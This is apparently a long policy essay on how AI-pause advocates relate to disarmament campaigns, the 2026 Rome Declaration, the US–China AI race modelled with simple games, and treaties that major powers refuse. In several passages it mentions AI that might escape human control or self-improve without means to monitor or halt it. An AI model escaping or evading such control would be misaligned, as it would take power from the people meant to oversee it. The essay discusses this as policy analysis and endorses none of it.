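In practice Aguirre and Stop Killer Robots would write similar treaties. FLI has advocated a prohibition on autonomous weapons that kill people with physical force, and Aguirre would not restrict most missile defences. He calls it a "deep moral error" to let a machine decide to take a life. But he would begin with weapons that offer major powers little military advantage, and he thinks the Biological Weapons Convention is a better model than the landmine treaty, which the humanitarian groups are proud of because it made no exception for military usefulness.

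The difference could matter late in a negotiation. Suppose governments offered to ban swarms of small drones but allow a sentry gun that fires at anyone near a fence. The offer would remove most of the danger of cheap mass killing, so someone who agreed with only Aguirre's second reason could accept it. Stop Killer Robots could not easily accept it, because the gun would still reduce a person to a target on a sensor.

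FLI is almost alone in connecting these subjects, but Founders Pledge does so too. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* makes a similar argument to philanthropic donors, that military AI could make great-power war, nuclear instability and AI accidents more likely and that the field is underfunded. Donors who accept this might well support disarmament groups, but as a way to prevent a catastrophe, and they could move their money if they found a better one.

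### Beatrice Fihn and Lex International

People can carry contacts and methods between fields without a formal agreement between organisations. Beatrice Fihn led ICAN and accepted the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf. She now directs the Lex International Fund, which, according to UNIDIR's *Beatrice Fihn*, supports the development of international law. Lex works on both nuclear and autonomous weapons. According to the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation's *Honoring Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2025), Lex's programme manager, Emma Pike, told a conference in Oslo in August 2025 that campaigners needed simpler and more emotional language about nuclear weapons, particularly on Instagram and TikTok.

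In Lex's newsletter, *Spoiler Alert*, Magnus Løvold covered the November talks on autonomous weapons almost hour by hour. He put Tegmark's reaction directly before van Rooijen's and presented the two as being on the same side. Fihn complained that governments were "pushing the can down the road". Lex, at least, seems to regard FLI as an ordinary part of the movement for a treaty.

Lex also shares a funding source with the two main campaigns, ICAN and Stop Killer Robots. The Geneva-based Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, which administers funds for other donors, hosts Lex and runs a Peace Fund for all three groups. Donors to the Peace Fund say how they would like their gift divided. In 2025 Stop Killer Robots received most of its funding through the foundation. Because the accounts name the foundation and not the original donors, they do not show whether any of those donors came from AI safety.

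Some of the language in the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation's *Presenting the Peace Fund* (2026) would appeal to effective altruists. The document calls nuclear weapons "extinction-level weapons", mentions preventing nuclear winter, and praises the three organisations for keeping costs low to "maximize impact". But a fundraiser with no ties to effective altruism could have used the same language to impress a businessman.

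Fihn's career is good evidence that nuclear disarmament and the campaign against autonomous weapons are closely related, since they share people, methods and money. It is much weaker evidence of a link to concern about superintelligence, because she moved from one humanitarian campaign to a fund that helps others like it and never had to take a view on whether AI might escape human control.

Some AI scientists have, in turn, supported disarmament campaigns. Stop Killer Robots is proud that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, was one of the first AI experts to endorse new international law on autonomous weapons. Hinton is now better known for warning that AI could take control from humanity. A person or an organisation can hold both views, but Hinton's endorsement does not commit the campaign to sharing his fears.

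### The Rome Declaration

In July 2026 more than 200 people met for three days at the Pope's summer residence near Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war. They included Nobel laureates in several subjects, leaders of peace organisations, clergy from several faiths, and experts from more than 30 institutions that study nuclear weapons. AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also attended. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that the organisers said the AI race was as dangerous as the nuclear one and thought nobody could govern the two separately any longer.

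The meeting followed an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV that asked governments and civil society not to leave decisions about AI to a technological elite. The Pope has given these groups some common ground. Stop Killer Robots drafted a letter to him after his election in 2025 to encourage his warnings about autonomous weapons, and Tegmark invoked him in Geneva.

At the end the participants issued the Rome Declaration, which calls for measures to prevent "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" in AI systems "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". Under this wording, a company that could monitor and halt the process would be free to continue, whereas Aguirre called two months later for a halt to recursive self-improvement. Amodei could accept the Rome wording without changing his plan. MIRI would say that nobody can be sure of switching off a superintelligence,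 so the condition would either forbid the process altogether or give false comfort.

The declaration is firmer about nuclear weapons, for which it does use the word "halt". It calls on governments to stop expanding their arsenals and to resume negotiations on arms control and disarmament. It also proposes a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control and launch nuclear weapons, so that people keep meaningful control of them. The phrase "meaningful control" comes from the debate on killer robots, in which Stop Killer Robots wants a person to be answerable for every attack. Applied to nuclear weapons, that requirement would still allow a president to launch a missile after careful thought. On this point the declaration is therefore closer to strategic arms control than to ICAN, which wants nobody to have nuclear weapons.

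Researchers did not commit their employers to the assembly's conclusions by attending, and the text is vague enough for people with opposite views on the AI race to approve of it. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, called it a useful starting point whose value would depend on what governments and developers did next. Still, staff of the companies running the race spent three days in discussion with leaders of the peace movement, which is evidence against the idea that only halt advocates talk to the movement.

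### Whether the pattern belongs to a faction

The ties with the best documentation look like this, with the strongest at the top:

| Tie | AI side | Disarmament or arms control side | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | FLI | Article 36 | 2015 |
| Grant of $1.5 million | FLI | Federation of American Scientists | 2024 |
| Cosponsored forum | FLI | Red Cross committee, UN Human Rights Office, The Elders, six governments | September 2026 |
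| Conference and declaration | Experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Peace organisations and nuclear experts | July 2026 |
| Signatures on a pledge | FLI | Article 36, UNA-UK, New Zealand campaigners | 2018 |
| Similar public statements | FLI | Stop Killer Robots, Lex International | November 2026 |

FLI appears in every row but one, so the pattern may reflect one organisation's history more than the outlook of halt advocates in general. FLI set out in 2014 to reduce large risks from several technologies, and it still works on nuclear risk. An organisation with those aims would probably have met disarmament campaigners whatever it thought about superintelligence. The timing supports this reading, since FLI was funding Article 36 in 2015, before it asked anyone to pause frontier AI.

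Other halt advocates have less obvious reasons to work with disarmament groups. PauseAI cites the treaty on blinding lasers as a precedent, but a second campaign on weapons would strain its rule of making a single demand. MIRI borrows from the history of arms control, but its draft treaty includes military strikes, which a peace group might find hard to defend to its members. ControlAI concentrates on superintelligence. Each could still work with disarmament groups. Citing the same precedents is not itself collaboration, but it might help to start a conversation.

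The halt advocates' broadest coalition is behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), PauseAI and ControlAI all support. FLI's summary presents a choice between replacing people in ever more roles, which would concentrate power in unaccountable institutions, and developing trustworthy AI that protects dignity and liberty. A campaigner against digital dehumanisation could agree with nearly all of that. But the declaration's supporters also include unions and religious groups, and because it appeals to so many kinds of people, a signature is a poor guide to what any one of them thinks about arms races. The same is true of the 2025 statement on superintelligence. It has 134,015 signatures, according to FLI's list of open letters, so it would be unsurprising if a few disarmament campaigners had signed, and their signatures would not commit their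 organisations.

Opposition to killer robots was never limited to people who wanted to stop AI. In 2017, 137 chief executives of AI companies asked the UN to ban them. Musk, who helped pay for FLI's research grants, later founded a company that builds frontier models.

Lead strategists can draw on strategic arms control more easily, because it allows a country to keep its advantage while it negotiates. Amodei and his company have compared their proposals to Cold War missile treaties, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang borrowed from nuclear deterrence. Their use of these ideas does not show that arms control experts helped write the proposals or approve of them. Halt advocates can also fund the same expertise, as FLI did with its grant to the Federation of American Scientists.

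Humanitarian groups sometimes also quote lead strategists to support their case. Access Now published a joint civil society statement on military AI that quotes Anthropic's view that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". This supports the campaigners' conclusion for now, but the objection will no longer apply once engineers make such weapons reliable. Stop Killer Robots would still want to ban a reliable machine that targets people.

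## Does a technological lead make AI safer?

Amodei thinks a lead gives a democracy time to work on safety. Halt advocates think a race to superintelligence endangers the winner as much as the loser. Here they sound most like disarmament campaigners such as ICAN, which argues that having better nuclear weapons than a rival does not make a country safe. ICAN fears that deterrence will fail and somebody will fire the weapons, while halt advocates fear that a superintelligence would harm its owners without anybody deciding to use it. Both can support their claim that getting ahead does not make a country secure with an old argument from international relations.

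### The security dilemma

The German scholar John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. A state that arms only to defend itself may frighten its neighbours, because they cannot be sure what it intends. They arm in response, the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and all end up less secure although none wanted a conflict. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when attackers have the advantage.

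AI largely meets the first of these conditions. A model that finds flaws in American software for engineers to fix could also find flaws in Chinese software, and officials in Beijing cannot tell from outside how it is being used. It is less clear that attackers have the advantage, since defenders can use the same models. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that American politicians worsen the dilemma by talking about a race. Each country then sees the other's investment as hostile, and the mistaken belief that they are racing may cause a real race.

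Even in this dilemma, arming is sometimes the right choice, because some rivals do mean harm. But a state has to decide whether to arm without knowing whether its rival is one of them.

### A model of the race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

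A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the best team is ahead of the runner-up by ∆. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety more than ∆ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, winning in this way is worth at most s − ∆ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Cutting safety therefore pays only if

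s − ∆ > s(1 − e), or s > ∆/e.

So the leader can afford a safety level of ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1, before the runner-up has a reason to gamble.

This formula expresses the lead strategists' argument. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead causes a disaster 80% of the time, and one that is 0.6 ahead does so 40% of the time. Two teams that are exactly tied take no precautions. But enmity matters as much as the lead. A leader 0.3 ahead where e = 0.5 has a safety level of 0.6. If it increases its lead to 0.5 by methods that double the enmity, its safety level falls to 0.5. Someone who favours export controls on these grounds has to believe that the controls increase the American lead by a greater proportion than they increase enmity.

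Capability in the model is a random number between 0 and µ, and a small µ means that skimping on safety matters more than skill. With µ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
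| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is less likely when there is less enmity between teams and, in most cases, when there are fewer teams. Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a team that knows its rival is close behind will cut its precautions. This complicates the case for openness between laboratories, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and that teams on good terms could agree to do better than the equilibrium.

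The percentages depend on invented units, so only their direction is meaningful. Armstrong and his co-authors also admit that they gave every pair of teams the same enmity and had the teams settle on their choices immediately, without watching and reacting to each other first. Two other simplifications matter more to the dispute about China. Teams in the model cannot buy capability, steal it or sign a treaty, and a team that goes slowly enough is certain to be safe, which MIRI denies.

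### A game between two states

A simpler game, also with invented numbers, shows how fear of catastrophe and trust in a rival combine. Two states each choose whether to hold back or to race. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Whenever anyone races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, which leaves both states with −10 instead of what they would have had. The first state's expected payoffs are then:

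| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | −10p |
| **Race** | 4 − 14p | 1 − 11p |

If p is zero, this is the prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. With a risk of catastrophe, racing alone is better than mutual restraint only if 4 − 14p > 3, so p must be below 1/14, or about 7%. Above that, neither state would want to break a halt that it expected the other to keep.

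A government that expects its rival to race still has a good reason to race too, even if the race terrifies it, because 1 − 11p is greater than −10p for any p below 1. If p is 20%, each state can expect −1.2 if both race, which is far worse than 3 but better than the −2 it would get by holding back alone.

How much trust would be enough? Let t be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is the better choice if

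t > (1 − p)/13p.

| Probability of catastrophe if anyone races (p) | Trust needed to hold back (t) |
|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough |
| 10% | More than 69% |
| 14% | More than 47% |
| 30% | More than 18% |
| 50% | More than 8% |

The values 5%, 14% and 30% come from the surveys that PauseAI cites. The surveys were not about racing in particular, but they show that experts disagree enough to change the answer.

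Much of the split comes from disagreement about these two numbers, the risk of catastrophe and the chance of Chinese restraint. Someone at MIRI, who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, would prefer a halt even with very little trust in China. A hawk who puts the risk at 5% would race even if China had sincerely stopped. Someone who puts the risk at 14% and the chance of Chinese restraint at 20% would keep racing, but would gladly join a halt that inspectors could verify, because they could then trust that China had stopped. Amodei's position in December looks much like this last one.

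Lead strategists also dispute the assumption that p is the same for both states. Suppose an American race carries a 5% risk because American companies are careful, and a Chinese one carries 30%. Racing alone then gives the United States a payoff of 3.3, so it should race even against a rival it trusts. But Chinese officials may believe the same thing with the countries reversed. Both states would then race, and at least one would be wrong about the risk.

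Halt advocates can also dispute the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If the risk p is 20% with one racer and 30% with two, joining the race has an expected value of −2.3 and holding back has one of −2. A state should then stay out even if its rival races. This is the best argument for a country stopping alone, but it depends on competition making developers much more careless, and nobody has measured that effect.

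### How far ahead the United States is

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures the American lead in months. Other organisations compare scores, including Stanford, in a report summarised by Caixin Global (2026), and Bloomberg Intelligence, whose figures appear in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the American and British governments tested in July how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could carry out cyberattacks.

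Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compare models that anyone can download with the best closed ones. This comparison indicates China's position because Chinese companies make the strongest downloadable models, but only roughly, because they do not release everything they have.

| Date | What was compared | American or closed-model lead | Source |
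|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Overall capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | Performance of the top models | 2.7% | Stanford, in Caixin Global |
| June 2026 | Performance of the top models | 6%, down from 9% in May | Bloomberg Intelligence |
| July 2026 | Cyberattack tasks | 76.2% for top US models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 | US and UK governments |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
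| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against the closed frontier | 93 days | Raschka |

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. A few points on a test can represent months of work. Epoch AI found that downloadable models in early 2026 were eight points behind on its index, or about four months. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that, because companies release models in jumps, the measured lag also depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth curve through all the American models.

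Companies' claims about their own models add to the confusion. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, but the governments' test contradicts that, at least for hacking. That same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive put his company's lead at 6 to 12 months, according to 观察者网's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026). The same article reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the best Chinese models had been six to nine months behind but might now be only two or three.

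The lead in chips is longer. Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought was worth one to two years. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic and reported by The Decoder, Huawei would supply only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies have stayed close anyway, which Anthropic attributes to their smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models.

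On most of these measures, the lead in models is between three and seven months. Amodei would slow down by no more than the lead, but he hopes to gain a year or two for safety work, which he thinks would greatly reduce the risk. His rule does not allow that long a delay unless export controls or the slowdown itself also hold China back considerably.

### What leaders have done with a lead

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it for safety. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The examples outsiders can most easily assess are the delay to its next model and its 14-day waiting period, and the AI Futures Project has tried to estimate their value.

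Lifland published the estimates the day after Amodei's essay. They come from the group's model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Postponing the first stage of training by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. If Anthropic instead waited 14 days before using each new AI model for research, throughout the period of rapid progress, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and be able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

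For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, the delays are about two months and three and a half to five months. Lifland calls this scenario generous because it assumes the law is in force by January 2027 and covers even small improvements to an AI model. These medians all have wide ranges. Gould and Bostock, who ran the same forecasting model separately, found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because a company has to wait again with each new generation of AI.

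The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, but it welcomed the waiting period and thought Anthropic's experiment would be useful practice. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher. In September he had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, though other factors may have moved the price.

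These are also cases of companies giving up time to one another, which is different from a country giving up time to its rival. The American government has mostly used the race as a reason to ask less of companies. Arbel and Tokson note that President Trump cancelled his predecessor's rules on safety reporting, that his administration titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". More recently the White House has moved a little the other way. Amodei writes that its Accord on Super Intelligence favours steps like the embedded evaluators he proposed, which would reduce the country's lead very little.

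There is some evidence that a company will use weeks of its lead for safety work, especially after a frightening incident, but none yet that a government will use months. This doesn't prove that a government never would, since those who favor keeping a lead for safety propose giving up the most time at the most dangerous stage, which they would say has only just begun.

### Pause first, race last

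Lifland wants an agreement with China because he does not think months would be enough to make a superintelligence safe. He believes that researchers, even with AI helping them, are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to do it.

The pause that the AI Futures Project called for in December is the first step of a plan in which the United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

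The group hopes for the agreement described in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by AI Futures Project in which a deal between the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that it would spread development that might otherwise take a single year over perhaps a decade. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo sets out the plan's principles. Governments would forbid rapid self-improvement, make the largest training centres publish their research, and let several companies in several countries reach similar levels. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy computing power that the other had built since signing it.

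In the two-state game, each side has to choose without seeing what the other does. The AI Futures Project proposes a different game, in which one state holds back first, watches, and changes course if its rival races. That state risks losing time before it notices. A three-month pause would leave the United States still ahead if it started with a seven-month lead, but level with China if it started with a three-month lead. China might also deliberately draw out the talks. Lifland's condition that American companies resume if talks fail is meant to deal with this, but an official would have to decide that the talks had failed, and someone could always argue for giving them another month.

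If that happened, the group would be following a strategy close to Amodei's, with a shorter lead. But it would try for an agreement before finding out whether the lead was long enough, whereas Amodei would start with what democracies can do by themselves.

### The entente delusion

In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), Tegmark argued against Amodei's idea that a coalition of democracies should beat its rivals to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. He wrote that some supporters of the strategy privately call it "crush China". He claimed that the strategy was against American national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

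Tegmark told commenters that an uncontrollable AI would take power away from whichever government let a company build it. He argued that neither Washington nor the Chinese Communist Party wants that, so each would ban such a system at home once it understood the danger, with or without a treaty, and would then want to stop everyone else from building one. He blamed the delay in understanding on a well-funded disinformation campaign, which he compared to those for tobacco and leaded petrol.

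A commenter asked whether Tegmark would support an entente if China clearly refused to cooperate. Tegmark replied that it was a mistake to think either country would abstain only because of an agreement. In terms of the game, he thinks p is close to 1. A state then gains almost nothing by racing against another that is racing, and holding back is better if two racers are even slightly more dangerous than one. That conclusion is sound for someone with Tegmark's estimate of the risk, but it doesn't give a president who puts the risk at 10% and expects China to race any reason to stop.

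In February 2025, ChinaTalk asked Amodei how someone who had warned about races could support export controls. He said he was still worried about a race, but most worried about an even one. If the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, he argued, both would rationally keep going because the technology has so much economic and military value, and only very strong evidence of danger would stop them. Armstrong and his co-authors reached the same result for teams that are evenly matched and hostile.

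Kokotajlo wants several companies in several countries to reach similar levels of AI capability under an enforced agreement. Near equality would then help keep the peace, since nobody need fear that a rival is about to win. This is compatible with Amodei's fear of an even race, which is the most dangerous kind when there is no enforced agreement. This suggests that a lead is worth more the less one expects from diplomacy, which also makes it harder to give up if diplomacy succeeds.

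Bauschard objects that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but treating the same AI as an obedient tool of the state when he writes about China. This is a little unfair, since Amodei mentions both dangers and presents Chinese domination as what might happen if China kept control of its AI. But the two dangers call for different policies. A lead helps against a Chinese AI that obeys the state, but it helps against one that escapes control only if the leader uses the time to learn how to build AI safely and others then copy the method, or if the leader's own AI can contain the escaped one.

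Developing AI faster probably doesn't produce a lasting lead either. Arbel and Tokson point out that knowledge about AI leaks to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that the West has kept its lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because these depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. That supports export controls more than it supports faster AI development.

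Recursive self-improvement might be an exception, if it lets a leader pull away faster than anyone can copy. Arbel and Tokson doubted this in May 2026, because they expected diminishing returns and thought chips and electricity would limit everyone. Since then AI has begun to speed up AI research noticeably, as Amodei reported in September, so the exception deserves more weight than they gave it. But Chinese models were only about three months behind in December, so the faster pace has not yet given American companies an unassailable lead.

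### Who benefits from the race story

Some critics doubt the premise of a race with China. Transformer traces the idea through a decade of lobbying. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would help Chinese companies. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests, ran a website claiming that the bill would let China take the lead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake, and soon afterwards launched an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion.

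Transformer also argues that Washington misreads Beijing. China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore" paths to general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, as a serious state effort would probably require. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded think tanks that helped to shape American chip controls. The article criticises the thinking behind those controls, so the connection does not seem to have softened its criticism.

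Scott Alexander accepts that there is a race but doubts the sincerity of people who cite it to oppose safety rules. He calculated that the testing and disclosure rules under discussion when he wrote would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model. If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best, it could still train one 9.8 times as large under those rules. By contrast, one proposal to sell China advanced chips would have cut the American advantage in new computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. Some of the loudest opponents of safety rules supported such sales, and concern about China does not easily explain that combination. Alexander's arithmetic does not cover the slowdowns proposed in 2026, which would set developers back by far more than 2%.

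The rivalry can be real even if companies profit from saying so. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both countries were still racing to build more powerful models even as they expressed concern about the risks. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all spoken of pursuing AGI. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges.

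There is therefore strong evidence of a rivalry between companies, and between governments that want the economic and military benefits, but much weaker evidence that China's leaders are racing to build superintelligence first. Alexander describes their strategy as following closely. They accept models one or two years behind America's while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. A country with that strategy is less likely to race ahead if the United States slows down. It also has less reason to fear superintelligence, and so to make sacrifices to prevent it.

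Talk of a race may make it harder to argue for AI safety in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its plan for winning the AI race. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

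## Can a treaty work when major powers refuse it?

Halt advocates and disarmament groups both want binding law, but a treaty that some powers ignore is much more useful to the disarmament groups. If nine countries out of ten give up landmines, far fewer people step on them, whatever the tenth country does. But if MIRI is right about the danger of superintelligence, a single country that builds it can kill everyone, even if all the others have given it up.

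### Making law without the major powers

When a consensus forum fails, governments that want a ban can leave it, write a treaty among themselves and invite other states to join. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in fourteen months. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited states to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been written, and 122 states signed it that December. The United States joined the final negotiations but stayed out of the treaty after failing to get an exception for Korea. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out.

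Campaigners expect such a treaty to change the behaviour of countries that never sign it. A government that still uses the weapon has to explain itself to voters and allies. Manufacturers lose customers, and some investors drop them. Armies that fight alongside treaty members have to plan for partners who may not help with tasks such as laying or transporting mines. These pressures don't require the holdout's consent or inspections on its territory, but they do depend on the holdout caring about its reputation, its allies or its access to money.

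The ban on antipersonnel landmines is the best case for the theory that a treaty can work when major powers refuse it. More than 50 countries once produced these mines, and by the early 2020s only about a dozen still did or reserved the right to. Treaty members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States hardly used mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, but it had stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the treaty does not fully explain American restraint. In November 2024 President Biden agreed to send some to Ukraine, which had promised as a treaty member never to acquire them.

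Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell to around 3,500 in 2013 but were above 6,000 in 2024, as wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine left more of them behind. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. Ukraine had announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the treaty does not provide for suspension, and a member that is at war when it tries to withdraw remains bound until the war ends.

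These withdrawals show that a country's refusal to join a humanitarian treaty can lead its neighbours to leave, though this isn't inevitable, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in. The other members, most of them far from Russia, lost little protection when Finland left, because Finnish mines don't endanger people in countries such as Mozambique.

| Treaty | Members in early 2026 | Some of the holdouts | Withdrawals | Effects outside the membership |
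|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines (1997) | About 160 | United States, Russia, China, India | Five, in 2025–26 | Few producers left and hardly any open trade, but heavy use by Russia |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | About 110 | United States, Russia, China, Ukraine | Lithuania, in 2025 | The last American manufacturer stopped in 2016, but both sides have used them in Ukraine |
| Nuclear weapons (2017) | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states | None | Some pension funds sold their shares in manufacturers, but no arsenal has shrunk because of the treaty |

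Textron, the American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them and cited falling orders and the political climate, roughly as the campaigners had predicted. But the American government kept its stockpile and began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023.

The nuclear treaty is the hardest test, since every country that has the weapon is a holdout. Governments with nuclear weapons think their survival depends on them, and disapproval from countries that never had any has not changed their minds. ICAN can fairly say that stigma takes decades to work. Still, the record suggests that bans without the great powers work best on weapons that armies can easily replace. Superintelligence would be nothing like that, because a government that believed it could control one would value it more than any weapon it has.

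### Geneva, November 2026

Autonomous weapons are somewhere between landmines and nuclear weapons in military value. Campaigners spent years trying to regulate them inside the CCW, whose 128 members include the major powers. The CCW conference of 16 to 21 November 2026 was to decide whether to begin negotiations on binding rules. Before it opened, the United States and Russia looked set to resist, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.

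Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how the talks first stalled on the Monday, when Russia refused to approve the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights. When talks resumed, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count. About a dozen governments wanted to finish within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of that push.

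The majority then spent two days giving ground. Løvold followed the changes to the text:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
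| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow allowing it to agree to any negotiations. The United States had also worked to weaken the text, but because one objection is enough to block a proposal in the CCW, nobody can tell whether the United States would have blocked this one alone.

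The verb dropped from the mandate matters less than the other words dropped with it. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, asked a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later states adopted one. That committee was told to write a convention, whereas the CCW's members have until 2028 to write something that may not be legally binding, and any of them can veto it. The mandate does at least keep Russia and the United States in the talks, and Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Negotiators told WNYC, in *Killer robots* (2026), that it was better than nothing and proved that the UN could still do disarmament.

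Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem would have to seek a treaty elsewhere, and the Future of Life Institute agreed. Those states could follow the landmine campaigners' example and write one on their own, or use the General Assembly, as Aguirre had suggested. Either way, the treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it.

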